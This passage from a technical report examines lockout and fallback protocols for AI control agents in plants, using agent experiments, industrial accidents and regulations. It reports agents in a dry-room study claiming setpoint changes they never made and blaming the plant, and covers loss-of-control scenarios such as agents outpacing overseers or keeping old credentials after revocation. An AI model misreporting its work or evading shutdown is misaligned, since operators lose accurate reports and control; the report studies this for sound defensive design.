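Most of these refusals don't suggest a dangerous agent. In 11 of the 15 attempts to change a forbidden setpoint, the agent tried to change the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply air. In another run, the safety layer refused a change to the drying rotor, and 10 seconds later the agent made a permitted change that brought the chamber into range. Locking the agent out at the first refusal would have ended that run before it succeeded.

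Joo and Kim stopped any run after five consecutive refusals, which happened once. The agent was trying to warm the chamber and kept asking for more change after using up its permitted total. The chamber takes hours to respond fully, so waiting was probably the right choice.

The software ended every run by restoring the original setpoint, and the plant's ordinary controls carried on. This works well in a healthy plant, but it isn't always safe. In the acetone plant's leaking-drum scenario, restoring the original values would cancel a harmful change to the level setpoint, but it would also cancel the lower production rate that had kept the drum from running empty.

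A refusal counter would have missed the other failed run, in which the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. It noticed twice that the setpoint hadn't changed and blamed the plant both times. In at least 4 of the 14 runs, agents reported changes they hadn't made.

Joo and Kim also checked the agents' factual claims against the data the agents had at the time. Between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run were unsupported with GLM-5.2, a large open model used in most of the runs. The range was 4% to 19% with gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn.

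For a lockout, the escalation message should therefore come from the safety layer's log. An operator who relied on the agent's account of the three-hour run would have looked for a faulty actuator. A trigger based on progress could have detected the silent run.

Joo and Kim introduced no faults, and each run allowed changes to only one setpoint within a narrow range. The single lockout therefore happened when no hazard was approaching in the plant.

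### Handovers in engineering design

In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that change engineering designs, such as a plate for cooling a battery. Their system holds a change out of the official design until the agent supplies missing evidence. No physical process drifts towards a limit during the hold.

In the main test, a language model stated the action to take, and a fixed program simulated the design tool's response. The test had 72 tasks: 24 normal ones, 24 with ambiguous requirements and 24 in which conditions changed along the way. The researchers ran them all with the full rules and again with a lighter set of checks.

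| Outcome | Lighter checks | Full rules |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 52 | 54 |
| Hazardous change accepted | 16 | 0 |
| Handed to a human | 4 | 18 |

The full rules eliminated the hazardous changes, though usually with more handovers. The same rules defined which changes counted as hazardous, so finding none is weaker evidence than it seems.

All 18 handovers under the full rules happened when the model reached its limit of six turns. A scripted agent completed 69 of the 72 tasks under the same rules, so most were solvable, and the handovers mainly reflect the model's failure to find an acceptable revision. Wang and colleagues did not evaluate what happened after a human took over.

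None of the normal tasks needed a human, compared with 38% of the difficult ones. A disturbance that made many tasks difficult at once could therefore cause a surge of requests like the one in San Francisco.

Agents did much better when a hold identified what was missing. In another test, the researchers forced a hold on the first turn of each run. Under the full rules, the model supplied the missing evidence or repeated the required check within two turns in all 14 runs where it could. In the other two runs, the agent couldn't fix the problem, and both went to a human. With the lighter checks, the model submitted an unsafe change in all 16 runs. These results support giving an agent another attempt after a request for evidence, even in a system that locks agents out after repeated unsafe proposals.

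Requiring evidence can delay acceptable changes when the data are unreliable. In a simulation without a language model, Wang and colleagues made each of four required observations unavailable 20% of the time. The system held 55.5% of the acceptable changes, but released all of them when the data returned. Treating missing data as a pass avoided the holds but let through 48 of 200 hazardous changes. In a plant, a failed data service could put every agent on hold at once.

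In a separate set of tests using real design software, some failures involved no rejection. One model completed 42 of 48 tasks with extended reasoning off and 7 of 48 with it on. Of the 41 failures with reasoning on, 37 ended with a response that contained reasoning but no usable command. The two batches also shared computing time differently, so the reasoning setting may not explain the whole gap. A time limit would catch this kind of failure, though a rejection counter might not.

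The study also found three cases in which the software rejected a bracket whose mounting holes were too close to the edge, then approved the unchanged bracket after the plan listed acceptable hole positions. A lockout with the same weakness could end because the agent had submitted a better plan, even if the plant was no safer, so the reset should depend on fresh measurements of the process.

### Applying the results to lockouts in service

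The three studies end an unsuccessful series of attempts in different ways, and none follows a lockout through to a reset.

| | Acetone plant | Dry room | Design tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Simulated | Real | Simulated tools in the main test |
| Limit | Four proposals per decision | Five consecutive refusals | Six turns |
| What happened at the limit | No new command, or the best mitigation | Run ended and original setpoint restored | Handover to a human |
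| Hazard approaching | Yes | No | No |
| Main gap for lockouts | Retries used no process time | Only one lockout | No data on the human's response |

In the acetone plant, reaching the limit locks the agent out only briefly. On the repeated schedule, it can make a new decision 5 minutes later if the fault is still detectable. The results therefore can't show how the plant would fare if the agent stayed locked out until a human reset it.

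The studies also can't predict how often lockouts would happen in service. One lockout in 14 dry-room runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 34%, even for the same plant and tasks. In the design study, a quarter of the tasks ended with a human, but two-thirds of all the tasks were deliberately difficult. If the same pattern held, fewer than 0.4% of tasks would need a human when only 1 in 100 was difficult, and 38% would during a disturbance that made every task difficult.

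## What have accidents and grid disturbances shown about protective stops?

Experiments with agents are too short to show the effects of lockouts over years of service, but investigations of other protective systems show how a protective stop can cause harm. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a protective stop closed valves on a reactor's cooling system. In Spain in 2025, generators that disconnected to protect equipment helped cause a blackout in two countries. Most of the cases here involve conventional automation and none involves a language-model agent, so they show how protective stops fail, but not how often AI agents will cause such failures.

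### Fukushima's isolation valves

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, which could cool the reactor without pumps after a shutdown. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of water, condensed, and ran back to the reactor by gravity while the water in the tank boiled away. Each condenser had four motor-driven valves. Operators normally left three open and used the fourth to start and stop the cooling.

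Part of the pipework ran outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. A break there would release radioactive steam and drain water from the reactor, so the isolation logic closed all four valves if it detected the unusually high flow that a break causes. The logic was also designed to be fail-safe for pipe breaks, so it sent the close signal if it lost control power and could no longer detect one.

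An earthquake shut the reactor down at 2:46 pm on 11 March 2011, and the condensers started automatically. Operators soon stopped them because the reactor was cooling faster than the procedure allowed, then switched one on and off to control the pressure. That condenser was off at about 3:37 pm, when the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment. As the control power failed, the logic signalled the condenser valves to close.

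Motor-driven valves normally stay in position when they lose power. But the control logic could still close a valve if its motor had power when the signal arrived, and the valves inside the containment used a different power supply from those outside. How far each valve closed depended on which supply failed first, and the investigators could not determine how far the inside valves had closed.

The control room had also lost its indicator lamps, so the operators couldn't see the valve positions. At about 6:18 pm some battery power returned, and the lamps showed that the two outer valves of one condenser were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, a sign that the condenser was working. A few minutes later they closed one again, partly because they feared the tank had run dry, and they didn't reopen it until about 9:30 pm. An inspection months later found the tank about two-thirds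 full. TEPCO, the plant's owner, estimated that fuel damage began about four hours after the earthquake, shortly before 7 pm.

The Japanese government's investigation committee found that staff at the plant's emergency centre and at TEPCO's headquarters did not realise that losing power would close the valves. For hours they assumed the condenser was cooling the reactor, so although they had time to look for another way to cool it, they saw no reason to hurry.

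The isolation logic was not the only cause of the meltdown. The condenser was already off when the power failed, and operators would have needed power to restart it from the control room even if the logic had done nothing. But the logic may also have at least partly closed valves inside the containment that nobody could reach.

Its main weakness was that it treated a loss of power to the detector the same as a broken pipe. Leaving the valves alone when the detector lost power would not be clearly safer, since an earthquake can break a pipe and cut the power together. If an open break and a lost condenser were equally harmful, closing the valves would be right only when a break was more likely than not.

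A safety gate that fails closed has a similar problem, since it blocks actions both when it crashes and when it judges them unsafe. If the gate crashes, the operator should see "gate unavailable" instead of "action unsafe", because a crash is not evidence against the agent's proposal.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

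The fallback was meant to stop a damaged car from blocking traffic or being hit by another vehicle. Cruise's software chose whether the car should stay put or pull over based on the type of collision. Cruise wrote in its recall report to the US road safety agency that the software had wrongly classed the impact as a side collision, for which the response was to pull over. The company changed the software to keep the car stationary after a similar crash.

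A hold would have been much safer here. The car had already stopped on a city street, where the risk of another vehicle hitting it was small compared with the harm of driving over someone. An engineering analysis by Exponent, commissioned by Cruise, found that the car made its second stop because the woman's body had interfered with a wheel, which the software registered as a fault, and not because it had recognised her.

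Once the dragging began, no remote operator could have intervened in time. At a steady 7 miles an hour, a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, and a car accelerating from a stop needs only a few. The decision to move therefore had to be right before the car moved. When an impact has just put a person where the sensors can't see, failing to detect that person is weak evidence that moving is safe.

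Road testing would probably not have revealed the fault. Cruise estimated that, before the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such crashes occur at random, the chance of seeing at least one in 5 million miles is 5% to 39%. Simulating crashes with a person under the car would have tested for the fault more directly.

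Cruise's first written report to the road safety agency left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. Reports on a fallback should describe both what caused the first stop and what the machine did afterward.

Staying put isn't always the better choice for a robotaxi. During the San Francisco power cut, stopped Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles. A car that has just hit something needs a different response from one waiting at a dark traffic light, because it may have a person underneath and the waiting car almost certainly doesn't.

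### Data centres that left the grid together

On 10 July 2024, a fault on one power line in the eastern United States led data centres with a combined demand of about 1,500 megawatts to switch to their own backup power. The grid did not disconnect any of them. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces most of this drop in grid demand to equipment that counts voltage dips.

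A surge-protection device on the line had failed, causing a permanent short circuit. The protection system disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, as a recloser does. Because the fault was still there, these attempts caused further voltage dips. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

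Data centres ride through brief voltage dips with an uninterruptible power supply, which feeds the computers from a battery or a spinning flywheel. Battery systems normally return to grid power automatically once the voltage recovers. Some sites also count the dips, and after a set number, typically three within one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone manually reconnects it. NERC doesn't explain why the number is three, but repeated dips can be a sign of an outage that would outlast the batteries, so starting the generators early makes sense for a single site.

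The times that NERC recorded show how the counter would have run:

| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Dips within the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours. Another design, which uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, contributed to the rest of the loss. It starts at the first dip and typically also needs someone to switch it back.

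A counter like this would do little harm if only one site had it. But the same dips reached all the sites near this line within the same second, so counters with the same limit reached it together. NERC describes the setting as typical and doesn't claim that every site used it, but the settings only had to be similar enough for the third dip to trigger most of the counters.

Different limits would have spread out the loss. If a third of the 1,260 megawatts had been set to disconnect after three dips within a minute, a third after four and a third after five, 420 megawatts would have disconnected at the third dip and another 420 at the fourth. The rest would have stayed connected, because there were never five dips within a minute. The grid operator could also have waited more than a minute between the pairs of reclosing attempts. This would have kept the count of dips at two, but it would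 also keep the line out of service longer after a temporary fault. NERC recommends considering such loads when setting up automatic reclosing.

The consequences in 2024 were mild. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators disconnected voltage-support equipment. NERC warns that reconnecting so much load without coordination could have caused a second disturbance. In later slides, NERC (2025) calls the counter a "3 strikes you're out" approach and recommends making the industry more aware of it.

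On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a power line in northern Virginia out of service, and about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which triggered a second wave of about 1,100 megawatts. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes.

The 2024 and 2026 events both involved a mass switch to backup power, and Power Magazine treats them as the same failure mode. But PJM's preliminary account of the 2026 event describes a single fault and doesn't mention repeated dips, so the counters may have played no part in it. Changing the counters alone might therefore not prevent another event. A PJM official said the data centres disconnect too early, and compared the problem with earlier settings on wind and solar plants.

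### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated. Two experts from unaffected operators led the panel, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. It also included one expert each from the Spanish and Portuguese operators.

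The collapse involved reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it that day, so when one disconnected, the voltage rose. Overvoltage relays, which trip when the voltage gets too high, then disconnected more generators.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides for the report's release, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the following sequence:

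| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise as large renewable plants reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, which disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
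| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The third group of disconnections ended only about 21 seconds after the Granada trip. Each disconnection may have protected the equipment behind it, but together they made the overvoltage worse for the generators still connected.

### Which disconnections came too early?

The panel found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some relays had thresholds below the voltage that plants were required to withstand, according to Power Magazine, and some acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, adds that some relays measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid. The voltage at those measuring points can be high even when the grid is within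 limits.

Digital Substation counts ten or more trips that broke the requirements, while Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, counts at least nine incorrect disconnections. Red Eléctrica says the voltage on its network was within operating limits at the time, and points out that operators plan for the loss of any one element, not nine. It was responsible for running the grid that day, so it has an interest in this argument.

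Both figures are minimums. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that it could not identify the cause of some trips because fault recordings were missing. High readings can also be misleading. The grid voltage at one substation in the second group was 435.4 kilovolts at the time of the trip, but Modern Power Systems reports that the loss of generation may already have affected this reading.

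Even an exact count of premature trips wouldn't show how much of the blackout they caused. Suppose five plants have relays set to disconnect them at 434, 436, 438, 440 and 442 kilovolts, the rules require them to stay connected up to 435, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2.5 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 434, the first plant disconnects too early. This raises the voltage to 436.5, so the second plant disconnects, and the rest follow. Only the first relay was set too low, but if it had been set correctly, no plant would have disconnected at 434. If something else had pushed the voltage to 436, though, the four compliant plants would still have disconnected one after another.

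Spain's rules left little margin between the voltages permitted on the grid and those at which generators could disconnect. The rules allowed the 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in the harmonised European range. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, so some had no margin.

*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) proposes a protection-aware assessment that could predict chains of relay trips. It calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay after a possible first trip to identify which relays would trip next. It also flags equipment whose relay data are too poor to support a conclusion. A safety gate for a grid agent would need a similar calculation, because an action can be safe at its own connection point and still trip relays elsewhere.

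### What else caused the collapse?

The voltage was already rising quickly before the Granada transformer tripped. In the half hour before the trip, power and voltage had swung back and forth in two separate episodes. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the swings but also raised the voltage.

Most renewable plants could not counter the voltage rise because they ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in proportion to output. For example, a plant that produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power will absorb only 12 megavars if it cuts its output to 60 megawatts, even if the voltage is already too high. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

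Spain had large coils called shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and they didn't have time to reconnect them manually. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and the grid operators couldn't see or control most of them.

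According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical review by a US research institute, goes further and treats disconnections for overvoltage in ordinary operation as symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the review and supplied much of its data. Its emphasis on the grid suits their interests, while Red Eléctrica benefits from an emphasis on incorrect disconnections.

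The panel's explanation combines the two and is more convincing than either alone. Weak voltage control let the voltage rise quickly, and badly set or coordinated protection turned the rise into a cascade.

Spain and Portugal also had automatic defence plans, which worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. The plans disconnect customers when the frequency falls, because a low frequency usually means there is too little generation. This helps balance supply and demand, but leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. EPRI warns that such schemes can sometimes make an overvoltage worse. The panel recommended updating the plans to deal with fast voltage changes.

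### Comparing the four events

| Event | Hazard the response was for | Trigger | Action taken | Who could reverse it, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima unit 1 | Steam leaking from a broken pipe | Loss of control power | Closed valves on the cooling system | Control-room operators, in part, after nearly three hours |
| Cruise | A damaged car blocking traffic | A collision wrongly classed as a side impact | Drove off to pull over | Nobody in the few seconds available |
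| Data centres, 2024 | Computers losing power | Typically three voltage dips in a minute | Switched to backup power | Data-centre staff, after hours |
| Iberian blackout | Equipment damage from high voltage | Voltage above a relay's setting | Disconnected generators | Grid operators, who took up to 16 hours to restore power |

In three of the events, the trigger was only an indirect sign of the hazard. A dead detector suggested a broken pipe, a side impact suggested that the car could safely move, and three dips suggested a long outage. Many of the Spanish relays measured the hazard itself, but their response increased that hazard for everyone else.

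A rejection counter also relies on an indirect sign, so before choosing the lockout's action, designers should ask what that action would do if the trigger were wrong. Asking this would have revealed the risk of losing cooling at Fukushima and of a person being under the Cruise car's wheels.

No single default would have worked in all four cases. The Cruise car should have stayed still. At Fukushima, holding every valve in position would have left the condenser off, because the operators had closed one of its valves before the power failed. The reactor needed a fallback that could start cooling without the lost power supply. The data centres could probably have used their batteries during each dip and then returned to the grid. In Spain, staying connected would have supported the grid but exposed some equipment to higher voltage, so the right setting depended on how much voltage each plant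 could withstand.

People also had very different amounts of time to help in these events. In Virginia, operators had minutes to correct the frequency and voltage, and they did. At Fukushima, people had several hours but didn't know the position of the valves. During the Cruise collision and the Spanish cascade, escalation could not have helped because the harm happened within seconds.

The two grid disturbances are the most relevant warning for companies that run many copies of one control agent. If 200 copies share a safety gate and a retry budget, one bad update or unusual grid condition could lock out all 200 at once. Varying the retry budgets would only delay some lockouts if every agent eventually failed the same check. The fallback controllers therefore have to be able to run all 200 sites at the same time.

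Resetting protective stops needs coordination too. During the restoration in Spain, several attempts to rebuild local sections of the grid failed, and operators had to restart those areas from neighbouring ones. Solar plants that nobody could control were among the problems that made the sections hard to keep stable. Locked-out agents that manage electricity demand should therefore return in small groups, with a check on voltage and frequency before the next group starts.

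## How can a fallback protocol be tested, and what do the rules require?

Ordinary operation is a poor test of a fallback protocol because it rarely produces dangerous combinations like the one behind the Cruise collision, so designers have to cause lockouts on purpose and measure what the process does afterwards. European law and government guidance call for ways to stop an AI system or run without it, but designers still have to decide what state the equipment should end up in.

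### What a count of blocked actions hides

A supplier's claim that its safety gate blocked 2,400 actions in a year would be weak evidence of safety. The count rises if the agent is dangerous, but also if a limit is in the wrong place, as in Rosenthal's distillation column, or if the gate is too strict. It would be highest for a gate that rejected everything. It stays at zero if the agent does nothing, like the silent one in Joo and Kim's dry room.

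The table compares a year at two invented sites, where every lockout also calls an operator.

| Measure | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | 2,400 | 300 |
| Decisions with at least one rejection | 1,500 | 200 |
| Lockouts, each with an escalation | 60 | 12 |
| Total time locked out | 30 hours | 96 hours |
| False lockouts | 48 | 3 |
| Shutdowns within two hours of a lockout | 1 | 4 |
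| Escalations not answered in time | 2 | 5 |

Site B has far fewer blocked actions than site A, but its lockouts are a more serious problem. They last 8 hours on average, compared with 30 minutes at site A, and a third of them end in a shutdown. Site B needs a better fallback controller or more operators, while site A mostly needs a less strict gate.

A lockout is false if the rejected proposals would have kept the process within its limits. Engineers can't use the gate to check this, because it would repeat its own mistake, so they have to review a sample or replay the proposals in a more accurate simulation. Proposals that were harmless but useless belong in a separate category, because leaving the agent in control wouldn't have helped.

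A shutdown that follows a lockout may have another cause, because lockouts tend to happen during disturbances. Replaying the event with a different fallback helps to show whether the lockout caused the shutdown. If three of site B's four shutdowns would have happened under any available fallback, only one can be attributed to the protocol. The time window also matters, because in the acetone plant two agents' changes led to stops 50 to 60 minutes after the original fault had cleared, and a half-hour window would have missed them.

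The useful measure for escalations is the share that operators answer before the deadline stated in the message. A correct answer that arrives after the default action has started counts as a miss, and an average response time would not show it.

Showing that lockouts rarely cause harm takes many lockouts. If *n* independent lockouts cause no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A year without harm at site A would show only that the rate was below 5%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 lockouts without harm, or 5 years at site A and 25 at site B. A simulation can produce 300 lockouts much sooner, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

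### From hazards to testable constraints

Designers can find faults worth testing by working backwards from the harm. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues do this for AI coding agents inside an AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). One of their methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which several aviation and automotive standards refer to. It has four steps:

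1. List the unacceptable losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then invert each hazard into a constraint.
2. Map who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Work out how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Write scenarios that explain how that could happen.

One hazard is that the AI works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that detection and intervention must be faster than any safety-relevant action. If the overseers fall behind, a follow-up constraint requires the system to detect the delay and either slow the AI down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up.

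In a plant, a fallback protocol can be tested against a time limit: the time from a harmful command to an effective intervention must be shorter than the time to hazard. Suppose that, for the unstable process described earlier, monitoring takes 2 minutes to detect a bad command, the lockout takes 10 seconds, and the fallback takes 3 minutes to turn the process around. The total is just over 5 minutes. The process would reach its limit of *x* = 8 in 6.9 minutes from *x* = 4 but in only 4.7 minutes from *x* = 5, so the design passes at *x* = 4 and fails at *x* = 5.

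The follow-up constraint transfers less well to a plant. Holding back a coding agent's output usually only delays the work, but a plant's state keeps changing while a command waits, so the constraint is safe only where a hold is safe. Late review is also a bigger problem in a plant. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues model, people review flagged sessions about 30 minutes after they end. An agent that decides every 5 minutes would make six more decisions in that time.

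The third step works well for lockouts:

| How a lockout can be unsafe | What to measure |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | Harmful commands that reached the equipment |
| It happens when not needed | False lockouts |
| It comes too early or too late | Time to hazard remaining when it starts |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Repeat lockouts soon after a reset, and time locked out |

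Carlucci and colleagues leave the last category empty for their own stop command, presumably because ending a program takes only a moment. A lockout has a duration, so it can end too soon or last too long.

Several of their scenarios can be turned directly into tests. In one, a controller withdraws a permission but the AI keeps using a credential issued earlier. A tester can reproduce this by starting a lockout and then sending a command with the old credential. In another, the AI must cooperate in order to be shut down, so a tester should lock out an agent that has frozen. Processes that the AI started may also keep running after it has shut down. In a plant, one of these could be a setpoint change scheduled for an hour later.

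The company in the analysis is a composite built from public documents, and the researchers did not confirm that any of the scenarios occurs in practice. A language model drafted about 250 of the scenarios, and other analysts might have produced a different list. The analysis is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but not for estimating how likely each failure is.

It also points out that the published safety frameworks name someone who can expand an AI's use but nobody who can restrict it, so a plant's fallback protocol should name the people who may lock an agent out. It adds that a new model can behave differently overnight while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one, so the plant should repeat the tests after every model update.

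### Breaking each tier on purpose

Tests of a fallback protocol should start away from the real process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends starting on dedicated test infrastructure, then using more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then moving to production. The US cybersecurity agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies wrote the guidance together. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

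A minimum plan needs six tests.

| Injected fault | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Gate refuses everything | The agent loses control within its retry budget, a plain stop still works, and the process stays within its limits |
| Gate crashes | No ordinary command gets through, and the operator sees "gate unavailable" |
| Link fails | The fallback starts within a set time, no command runs twice, and screens mark old data as old |
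| Operator doesn't answer | The default action starts at the stated deadline and stays safe for the longest realistic absence |
| Many agents fail together | Every site stays within its limits without sharing a resource that runs out |
| Lockout at the worst moment | The process stays within its limits whenever the lockout begins |

The tester should set the gate to refuse every command during a disturbance, since almost any fallback passes on a steady plant. For the example tank, the tester blocks the outlet completely and opens the inlet fully, and the level must stay below 4 metres. This test also shows whether the fallback's own commands pass through the same gate, which would refuse them too.

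A gate can crash in the middle of a check, hang without answering, or fail just after accepting a command. After the restart, it must not release anything it was holding before the failure, and the rejection counter should keep its value.

To test how the protocol handles a lost link, testers should cut each direction separately, because an agent that loses only the acknowledgements may repeat its commands. They should also restore the link briefly and cut it again, to check that control doesn't switch back and forth.

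A test of how the fallback handles an absent operator is more realistic if the drill is unannounced and takes place at night or during a shift change. At a site with no crew, the fallback may have to run for days. The tester should then send a late approval, which the system must check against the current state of the process before acting.

Suppose 200 sites each charge batteries at 2 megawatts, and their fallback is to stop charging. If a shared fault triggered the fallback at every site, demand would drop by 400 megawatts within moments. Every site would pass its own test, but the grid operator might not accept a change of that size. If the sites resumed charging in groups of 20, each step would be limited to 40 megawatts.

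Testing lockouts at random times will probably miss the moment when a lockout is most dangerous. If a six-hour batch has one dangerous five-minute period, ten random lockouts have only a 13% chance of hitting it. A simulation can instead start a lockout at each of the 360 minutes and record the smallest safety margin in each run. The worst moment often falls between two steps of a procedure, for example after one valve has opened and before another has closed. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same problem in software, where a stop can interrupt an operation after it has deleted something and before it has written the replacement.

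Every test should continue through the reset so the tester can check that no old proposal runs and that the setpoints are suitable before the agent returns.

### Which control agents does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its main safety requirements for "high-risk" systems, and none of them applies yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

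| Type of system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including some in critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Through additions to the machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market on the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The provision doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change.

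Not every control agent will be high-risk. The infrastructure heading in Annex III covers "safety components" used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It could therefore include an agent on a power grid but not one in a chemical plant.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose, as defined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems that only optimise performance or automate a task. An AI-based safety gate would fit the narrower definition better than the agent it supervises.

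A supplier could therefore try to avoid the requirements by calling its agent an optimiser, even if the agent's setpoints determine how close the plant runs to its limits. This may not work, because the original definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as added wording, which suggests that this part remains. It is still uncertain how regulators will treat such an agent.

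### What Articles 14 and 15 require

The current text of the Act's provision on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

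The article requires the AI system to halt in a safe state, but it doesn't define that state or require the plant to halt. An agent could stop correctly while a drum drained or a standby pump stayed off. Because the article is meant to reduce risks to health and safety, a sensible designer would make sure the equipment is also left in a safe state. The emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, is more specific and forbids stops that create additional hazards.

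Article 14 is also about stops that a person triggers. It sets no retry budget and doesn't cover what should happen if nobody is there to press the button. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the company using it to implement. A plant owner who buys an agent may therefore have to supply the fallback controller.

The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closer to an automatic fallback. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows robustness to be "achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A fallback controller is thus one permitted way to meet the requirement, and the article sets no maximum switching time or minimum duration for the fallback.

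Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 has no matching requirement for lockouts or missed escalations. Carlucci and colleagues say current AI regulation generally doesn't require this kind of operating data. They recommend publishing summary figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

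### Guidance for industrial plants

The guidance from CISA and its partners is more direct about fallbacks than the AI Act, but it is voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to do the following:

- make sure any process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control
- set performance and safety thresholds at which the system switches back to non-AI control
- add the AI's failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to existing safety and incident procedures
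- limit how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop

They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. That would rule out using a language model as the only safety gate. This advice is consistent with the acetone-plant results, in which a language-model judge sometimes made the outcome worse.

The guidance doesn't prescribe a safe state, because each sector has its own safety states and procedures. It also gives no figures for the thresholds, so a plant could follow it with a lockout after three rejections or after ten, as long as it can justify the number.

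Manual control is a weaker fallback than it looks. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it. A plant that uses manual control as its fallback should test it regularly. For example, it could run one shift a month with the agent switched off and compare the number of alarms and limit violations with those in a normal shift.

### Rules for automated vehicles

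Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to road vehicles. The European Parliament and Council explain that the sector rules in the part of Annex I that lists vehicle safety laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15.

The existing vehicle rules are more specific about how to fall back. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads while a driver stays available. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It slows down with its hazard lights on and is meant to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 kilometres an hour at that rate takes about 9 seconds and 160 metres.

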